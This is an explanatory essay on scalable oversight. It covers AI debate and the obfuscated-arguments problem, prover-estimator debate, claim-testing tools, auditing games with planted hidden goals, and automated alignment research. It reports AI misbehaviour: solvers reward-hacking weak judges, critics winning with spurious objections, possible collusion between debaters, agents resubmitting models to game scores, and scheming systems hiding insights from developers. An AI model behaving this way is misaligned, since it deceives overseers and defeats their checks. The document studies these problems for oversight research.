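METR's and Apollo's reviewers have to judge each claim themselves. As AI systems take on harder work, some claims will be too difficult for any reviewer to judge without help, even with full access to the evidence. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge such work. Most of these methods split a hard question into easier ones.

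### The hope behind factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing it into small ones, each of which someone can answer without seeing the rest. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), thought it plausible that much of what an AI model knows can be supported by an argument divided in this way. The whole argument might be far too long for anyone to read, but a person could understand each step.

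The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with people. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews, without seeing the review or the other steps. They did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had only the top claim, but their combined judgements beat chance when the argument included one or two levels of supporting steps. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned of limitations in its method.

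In 2018, researchers proposed several ways to use this idea to train AI systems. Beth Barnes described one of them, iterated amplification, on the podcast AXRP (2021). You train a model to imitate you doing small tasks, then do a bigger task by giving parts of it to the model. You train a second model to imitate you and the first model working together, and repeat the process with harder tasks. In recursive reward modelling, simpler reward models help to supervise more complex ones. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that errors could spread from one level to the next. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which is right.

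### One debate, step by step

In this invented example, one AI system, the claimant, says that 1,024 invoices add up to $500,000. The true total is $490,000. The judge has time to open only one invoice, but a second AI system, the challenger, has added up all 1,024.

1. The claimant splits the claim in two. It says the first 512 invoices come to $260,000 and the other 512 to $240,000. The judge confirms that these figures add up to $500,000.
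2. The challenger knows that the first half comes to only $250,000, so it attacks that figure.
3. The claimant splits the first half into two groups of 256, and the challenger again attacks the wrong figure.
4. After ten splits, the dispute is about one invoice. The claimant says it is for $12,500. The judge opens it, reads $2,500 and rules for the challenger.

The judge has done ten small additions and read one invoice. That is enough because the argument is deductive. If two halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. By following the wrong figure each time, the challenger will eventually reach an invoice for which the claimant gave a wrong figure. If the total had been correct, the claimant could have given correct figures for every group, and the challenger would have lost whichever path it chose.

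The judge never looks at the other 1,023 invoices. She relies on the challenger to find a wrong figure if there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large code change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing its steps. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

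The split can also mislead, since a debater may offer true sub-claims that don't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's team found this problem when they tested debate with people. They added a question to every round about which answer the sub-claims favour, and the debaters could argue about that too. In the example of the company with ten experiments, a challenger could then attack S, the statement that the ten results together support the claim.

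### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited computing power could use it to settle questions far too large to work through alone. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find any flaw in an opponent's argument.

Barnes and Christiano found in experiments on physics problems that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

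They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose the question is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
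- It has no prime factor above X.
- So it has none at all.

Both debaters know that at least one of the first two lines is false. To keep identifying a false line as the ranges get narrower, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a wrong step that nobody can identify.

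Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. In their more general recipe, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and arguing for both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. The first is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, but the debaters don't know which. The debater can then split each of them in the same way with a new statement, and the whole argument will still have only one false part.

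| Rounds of splitting | Steps in the argument | Chance that a given step is false | Steps to check for a 90% chance of finding the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 922 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 943,719 |

The invoice example also had 1,024 items and one error, but the challenger could see which half to attack. Here the challenger can only guess, so a debate that follows one random path has a 0.1% chance of ending at the flaw after ten rounds. Nearly every local check of the argument will succeed even though the conclusion is false.

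Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics problems, and each already had around 30 claims. At the end points, the widest gap between the two sides' probabilities was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of the answer to a small question.

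A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but replied that an expert's distrust of an argument may come from long experience with similar problems. The expert may not be able to turn that experience into steps for a judge.

Another remedy is to make both sides write out their whole argument in advance, which works if the argument is short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can follow may be impossibly long even when an AI system's own reasoning is short.

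Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if there were one. Such an argument is either small or robust. A robust argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion has 1,000 supporting steps and fails only when at least 100 of them are wrong. If it does fail, a judge who checks 44 steps at random has about a 99% chance of finding a wrong one.

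### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator rates how likely each part of the defence is to be true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability for it.
2. The prover says whether it thinks the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
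3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. These figures imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the earlier one, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference, provided it predicted the direction correctly. If it predicted the wrong direction, it pays a penalty.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
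5. In the last round, a person answers a small question, and the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator was from that answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say that they are certainly not all true. When the prover picks one, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator will be off by 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

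In both halves of the theorem, d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

- Completeness: an honest prover that knows the answer to every sub-claim, and splits claims in a stable way, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover.

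A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% of the reward an honest prover is guaranteed. Training a prover to maximise its reward should push it towards correct answers.

A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, about a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, by the union bound. With three splits, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in 100 million when ρ is 100, which is far too small to be useful in training.

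If the prover has no stable way to split a claim, it will lose on average even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because otherwise false arguments of the same form would win. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for uncertain but plentiful evidence.

The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the estimator. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its figures against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The guarantee is also about average rewards over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

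The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others, instead of each sub-claim's overall probability. The three researchers who found and fixed the mistake are co-authors of the July 2026 version. That version also credits the proof checker Lean with showing that the second author had not fully understood earlier proofs.

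### What experiments have found

Guan and Hou tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models checked the final sub-claims. Neither role learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the sub-claims were only loosely related to the claims they should have supported, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

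Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, not to scale alone. Their evidence is weak, because they tried only small models, short debates and, for the largest model, 120 rounds of training. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts instead of on the debate's rewards. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, since the models failed at ordinary ones.

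Simpler debates have had better results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the model that proposed the solution argues for it and there is no critic.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Change in the judge's accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
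| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |

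Debate clearly helped in five of the eight cases, mainly by helping judges reject wrong solutions. But the judges seem to have deferred to the critic more than they weighed the arguments. With the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it was right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain part of the gap. Letting the debaters answer each other made no difference. One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the set-up is closer to an assisted grader than to a debate.

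In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a real opponent and trained the models. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve competition maths problems and, as a critic, to argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

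Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

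The critic's arguments could also mislead the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, alleging a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues report that, in a similar set-up, Wells and colleagues also saw the solver's accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

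These results are decent evidence that an AI critic can make a weak judge more useful, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong. They are much weaker evidence for factored cognition, because the debaters in the successful experiments exchanged only a few messages and didn't keep splitting a claim until one small question was left. The judges were also language models rather than people.

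### Two objections about safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods can handle an overall safety assessment.

They first object that some of the smaller questions will still need disputed judgement. The original proposals assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about, for example, how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. If the judge gets that question wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

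Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they call it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Slightly easier parts may not be enough. If people would judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time, and splitting it gives ten independent parts that must all be judged correctly, they would need about 96.5% accuracy on each part to match that.

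In a debate, the judge rules on only one part of the claim, and the debaters choose which part. A dishonest debater can therefore steer towards a question that people tend to get wrong.

The second objection is that the answers are hard to combine. The original form of debate splits a claim deductively, so one wrong invoice proves that the total is wrong. But the answers in a safety assessment are correlated probabilities. If ten studies all assume that the model can't recognise tests, a challenger who discredits one study hasn't discredited the other nine, and a judge who multiplies the ten answers as if they were independent will be far too confident.

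Debate researchers have partly addressed this. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, a debater can say that sub-claim B has a 50% chance of being true on its own but no chance if sub-claim A is true. The estimator in the newer form of debate gives a probability for every combination of sub-claims, which accounts for any correlation among them. But the number of combinations doubles with each added sub-claim, from 1,024 for ten sub-claims to more than a million for twenty.

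The theorem also assumes a fixed rule for deriving the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. For the invoices, the rule is addition. For the ten experiments, the rule would have to specify which combinations of results mean that the model has no hidden goals, which is what the reviewers disagree about.

### A safety case that relies on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues work out how debate training could support a safety case. They divide a claim about an AI system's safety into smaller claims using the claims-argument-evidence notation, adding side-claims wherever a step isn't deductive. They conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better techniques before relying on it.

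The theorem, at best, shows that a certain kind of training rewards correct answers. To get from there to a safe system, a developer would have to support several further claims, and other work on debate suggests what some of them are:

- Training actually reached the outcome that the theorem describes. Guan and Hou's training did not.
- People's answers to the small questions have no systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the problems still to solve.
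- The debaters don't hide information in their choice of sub-claims, which is on the same list.
- The system is as honest in use as it was in training. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this than about the other problems, because developers can keep training a system on data from its use.
- The debaters are trying to win and aren't working together to fool the judge.

A developer would also have to keep checking these claims after release. Feakins and colleagues complain that research on alignment safety cases pays too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life, which is the main purpose of safety cases in other industries.

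The claim about collusion is especially problematic if the aim is to show that a system isn't scheming. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that misaligned systems could easily collude, so they propose starting debate training with systems that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude. The developer would need evidence from outside the debate that the starting systems meet this condition.

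## Testing the conclusion itself

Splitting a claim into smaller questions helps people judge the argument for it. Researchers can also test the claim directly by working out what else must be true if the claim is true, and then checking those things. Sometimes the paper already contains the evidence for such a test.

### Writing a claim as a test

A claim written in prose often doesn't specify what evidence would refute it. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a software library meant to remove that ambiguity. Somebody first writes a declaration that specifies the cases the claim covers, the quantities it compares, the relation that must hold between them, and how far apart two rounded numbers must be for the difference to count. Ordinary code then applies the declaration to the tables of the paper being checked, so no language model decides whether the claim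 holds.

A claim about every case holds only if every case passes. A single failing case refutes it. If no case fails but some are too close to call, the verdict is "inconclusive".

*LCA-on-the-Line*, for example, proposes a way to predict how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The usual predictor is Top-1 accuracy, the share of familiar pictures for which the classifier's first guess is right. The paper's alternative, LCA distance, also reflects how bad the mistakes are, so mistaking a husky for a wolf counts for less than mistaking it for a teapot. *LCA-on-the-Line* claims that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets.

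| Dataset | Correlation using LCA distance | Correlation using Top-1 accuracy | Named in the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

The claim holds, and ARATest reports ImageNet-v2 as a documented boundary. The same numbers would have violated a claim that named all five datasets, and ARATest would have flagged a claim about unfamiliar pictures in general as an overclaim.

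The code can't check whether the authors had a good reason to leave out ImageNet-v2, so it would give the same verdict if an author had dropped a dataset just because it was inconvenient. Here the authors may well have had a good reason, because ImageNet-v2 closely imitates the original ImageNet pictures, so accuracy on the originals should predict accuracy on it.

### What happened to 243 claims

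He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research records, mostly about machine learning. Each record links a paper's claims to its evidence. An AI agent wrote the declarations, and an AI reviewer rejected those that changed a claim's meaning. Fifty-four claims had a faithful declaration and all the evidence they needed. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive.

Two violations exposed errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them. One paper stated that its training method, APT, was 8.4 times as fast as a rival on a model called RoBERTa. The paper's table gives training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The stated figure matches an earlier version of the paper. A careful reader could easily miss the error because the table doesn't include the ratio. The error doesn't undermine the paper's broader point, since APT was faster than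 stated.

Two other violations were smaller mismatches in the sources. The remaining four, half of the total, came from errors in translating papers into records. For example, the conversion software had swapped two column headings. These errors are much like the Lean statements that didn't match the intended theorem. He and colleagues sensibly treat a violation as a warning that somebody should look into.

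Rounding caused half of the inconclusive verdicts. For example, one paper reported a gain of 21.8 points (79.1 − 57.3). Each number could be off by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, and the table isn't precise enough to confirm the last digit.

The other 189 claims never reached a verdict:

| Why ARATest could not test the claim | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| It needs another method of verification | 123 |
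| Its meaning is unresolved | 49 |
| The evidence is missing or unusable | 16 |
| It needs an experiment that had not been run | 1 |

Most of these claims, including theorems and explanations of why a method works, are not simple relations between numbers in a table. The AI-written papers in earlier sections were weakest at such explanations. The catalogue of relations would probably cover an even smaller share of the claims in new papers, because He and colleagues designed it using these same 243 claims.

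### Planted errors and the limits of a pass

To compare ARATest with language models, He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the tables of two papers, for instance by swapping two values or changing one just enough to reverse a comparison. ARATest detected all 553. A language-model judge with the same evidence detected 342, and the same model with a calculator detected 319. The model didn't use the calculator in most cases and usually hit a length limit when it did, so the lower score isn't evidence that calculators make detection worse.

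The comparison understates how well the judges did. A judge got credit only if it identified the planted fault. The judge without a calculator missed 211 faults, but in 127 of those cases it had correctly rejected the claim because of a different failed comparison. Including those cases, it rejected the claim for about 85% of the faults. But its verdicts were unstable. When the researchers ran it five times on each of 504 sets of evidence, it gave the same verdict every time on only 396.

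This is good evidence for leaving arithmetic to ordinary code. The comparison didn't test whether AI agents can reliably write the declarations, because every method received a correct one. Neither ARATest nor the judges raised a false alarm on the valid examples, but there were only 19 of them.

A claim that passes may still be false. A new case can fail, and a single failure is enough to refute a claim about all cases, however many others pass. An author can also write a declaration that leaves out the difficult cases without the reviewer noticing, and the numbers in the table may be wrong.

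The invented company could easily declare "the model never used the password in 500 simulated jobs" and pass the check, but it couldn't write a comparable declaration for "the model has no hidden goals" because none of its tables has a column for goals.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined where the numbers in AI-written papers come from. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that AI agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, the study in which 114 of 135 papers failed for integrity problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A paper might report 91.3% as a model's accuracy on new data when that figure is its accuracy on the training data.

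The obvious automated check, searching the files for each number, would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right source and whether similar numbers nearby would match as well. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified came from the right place.

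The checker certified only about 23% of the numbers, but annotators found that most of the rest were also traceable. A person therefore needs to look at any number without a certificate rather than presume it false. Even a certified number may come from a badly designed experiment.

The team also had a different AI judge regrade 30 of the papers. The new judge ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order as the original judge but passed twice as many papers. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the judge, though the misattributed numbers show that the problem is real.

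Some systems try to prevent unsupported claims from the start. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-writing system that chooses its datasets, comparisons and result tables before running any experiments, and leaves the tables empty until it has measurements. In the developers' own test, the full set of checks and reviews raised detection of planted unsupported claims from 14% to 92%. About a quarter of the problems its AI reviewers raised were not real.

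If experiments keep contradicting the original idea, the system writes a failure report and starts again with a new idea. This is better than forcing the first idea to succeed. But readers need the failure reports as well as the finished paper, or they won't know how many ideas the system tried before one worked.

### Predicting something new

A claim written to fit existing results will agree with them. A harder test is to use the claim to predict something nobody has measured yet, especially when the prediction would probably be wrong if the claim were false.

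ARATest can also dispatch AI agents to rerun a paper's published code under new conditions. He and colleagues did this with MMD-FUSE, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. The paper gives a different value for a setting called temperature than the code uses. Across 4,000 matched pairs of runs, the test detected a difference about 4 percentage points less often with the paper's value than with the code's. Readers couldn't have learned this from the published tables. The 95% interval ran from 3.0 to 5.3 points, and the registered rule required all of it to lie within 5 points of zero, so the verdict was inconclusive.

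Such reruns need controls. In another of the MMD-FUSE tests, the researchers shuffled the labels so that no real difference remained. The detection rate had to drop, and it fell from about 21% to 7.5%. Without this control, a rerun that failed to change anything might have passed.

When agents ran a longer series of tests without human review, only 7 of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. In three of the four MMD-FUSE batches that passed, the agent had reused a random seed or row order already in the record, so it had largely repeated an old test when it was meant to gather new evidence.

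### Auditing games

Researchers can't look up whether a model is free of hidden goals, but they can plant one and see whether auditors find it, which is called an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had only learned about. This is a good example of a new prediction, because a model with a general goal of pleasing reward models should do this, while one that had only memorised a few tricks should not.

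Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found the goal, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth didn't have access to the training data or the model's weights.

If the invented company's auditors had first found goals like this one, their failure to find any in the company's own model would be better evidence that it has none. But one planted goal and four teams aren't enough to estimate how often audits succeed. A goal that developed by accident might also be harder to find than one researchers trained into a model. And auditors in a game have reason to expect there is something to find.

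Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar game for whole collections of research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another would search for them with AI help. The players could record which kinds of error survive each kind of review. To cover aggregation failures, they would also need sets of papers that are individually correct but misleading when combined.

### Condensing research into a few studies

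Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to make a large body of AI-made research small enough for people to check. They call it compactification:

1. An AI agent studies the existing papers and produces a few completely new pieces of research that capture what the papers found.
2. A second agent sees only the new work and predicts the conclusions of the original papers.
3. The first agent's score depends on how accurate those predictions are, and developers can use the score to train it.

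Suppose an agent condenses 1,000 papers into five studies. If a second agent can predict 900 of the original conclusions from those five, the five studies capture most of what the papers concluded. People can then examine the five carefully, with far fewer correlations between results to worry about.

The proposal has no published results yet. The score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, whether or not they are true. If all 1,000 papers wrongly assume that models can't recognise tests, five studies that make the same assumption could score very well. The conclusions might also be in the second agent's training data.

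A possible remedy is to score the five studies on predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet. This would test the condensed research against new results as well as the old papers, but it would cost more, and some of the most important experiments may be too dangerous to run.

### Testing alignment methods by their outcomes

In machine learning, researchers can often test a conclusion such as "this training method makes models less deceptive" by applying the method and measuring the outcome. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports several such tests of the methods that Anthropic's AI agents found for mitigating ten alignment failures.

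| Test | What was new | Result for the AI agents' methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen benchmark | Questions the agents never optimised for | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Audit by an AI | Scenarios invented during the audit, lasting 1, 3 or 5 turns | Better on almost every failure and length |
| Larger models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | The gains persisted |
| Ideas from 28 people | A comparison with experienced safety researchers | Better on all seven failures for which people had ideas |

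The unseen benchmarks differed in how closely they resembled the ones the agents had optimised for. The deception benchmark was a separate dataset that gave models different incentives to deceive. The power-seeking benchmark used different games from the same collection of text adventures. In a separate experiment, agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised, so success on an unseen benchmark wasn't guaranteed.

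The audits used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. They are a cleaner test than the unseen benchmarks, because the researchers had used the scores on those benchmarks to choose which method to audit. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, so any blind spot it had would have affected both steps.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it sounds. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had only a low score to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, but they do show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at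 about $4 an hour per agent compared with $150 for a researcher.

The check on general abilities was also weak. According to Chen and colleagues' blog version, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods passed anyway because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, which was enough to rule out a collapse but not lesser, real damage.

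In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is closer to the situation that matters for automated alignment, where a weaker model helps align a stronger one. But the agent had been optimising for Petri scores, so the audit was not an independent test of the kind used in the main experiments.

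A monitor also caught 39 cheating attempts among the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the final methods came from these attempts, though the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks and audits as only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also cannot optimise against failures that have no benchmark. Some serious failures might appear only after days of autonomous work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

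The paper is worded more carefully than the blog post. According to the post, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the paper refers to benchmarks specified in advance. The paper's wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks. The paper's title also drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence.

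### Can testing replace the argument?

Carlsmith expects much of alignment research to rely on experiments and formal methods. He uses "conceptual research" narrowly, to mean work that these methods can do little to evaluate. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't fit this definition because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems capable of expert alignment research without major advances that only philosophical judgement could assess. Those systems could then help with the harder questions.

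One critic replied with an example from biology. One way of measuring how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal gave about 1 millisecond, another gave about 10, and both results were repeatable. The critic thought one of the experiments wasn't measuring what its authors believed it was. Repeating both would never reveal this, so somebody had to question an assumption the authors hadn't realised they were making.

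Carlsmith answered that, once an AI system suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The critic agreed that people can usually verify a flaw that an AI system points out. But if the system reports that nothing is missing, they have no comparable way to confirm that. Carlsmith replied that other sciences have the same difficulty, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it there. That is a fair reply about research that resembles biology. It is less reassuring about whether a very capable system is scheming, since he acknowledges that a scheming AI researcher could withhold the insights people need.

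An argument from 2024, known as "automation collapse", questions how much work testing saves. Suppose an AI system invents a training method and people approve it because it passes their tests. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Passing the tests is a reason for trust only if an unsafe method would probably have failed them.
2. Whether it would have failed depends on the tests, and on how hard the AI system searched for a method that passes.
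3. Somebody has to argue that the tests are good enough. Unless people are willing to rely on the AI system's reasoning, they must make that argument themselves.
4. The argument has to address the same worries as a safety case for a method that people invented, such as whether the judges make systematic mistakes.

The automated plan therefore provides the same assurance as an ordinary human-designed one. Proponents of the argument don't think this rules out the plan, since automation could still make research much faster. But they want people to write the safety argument before the automated research begins. They also suggest that people who have such an argument may find a simpler design that needs less automation. For example, instead of letting an AI agent design its own traps for a model, people could train an attacker to rewrite situations until the model misbehaves.

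Anthropic's experiment fits this description well. The agents invented the methods, while people chose the failures and the benchmarks and had to judge how well the scores reflect real use. Chen and colleagues recommend much the same division of labour.

The two positions differ mainly in their assumptions about tests. Carlsmith assumes that, for much of alignment research, people can find tests that are safe to run and informative enough to correct mistakes. According to the collapse argument, such tests may exist, but people need a separate argument to show that the tests are representative. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a test of a very capable system can be both safe and realistic.

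The collapse argument is right that somebody has to justify the tests, but it doesn't show that this is always hard. Developers can check a test for sycophancy in ordinary conversations by comparing its scores with what happens after release, and they can usually recover from an error. Justifying a test is harder for a system that might wait years for one good opportunity to act against its developers, because they would need a test that the system would mistake for that opportunity.
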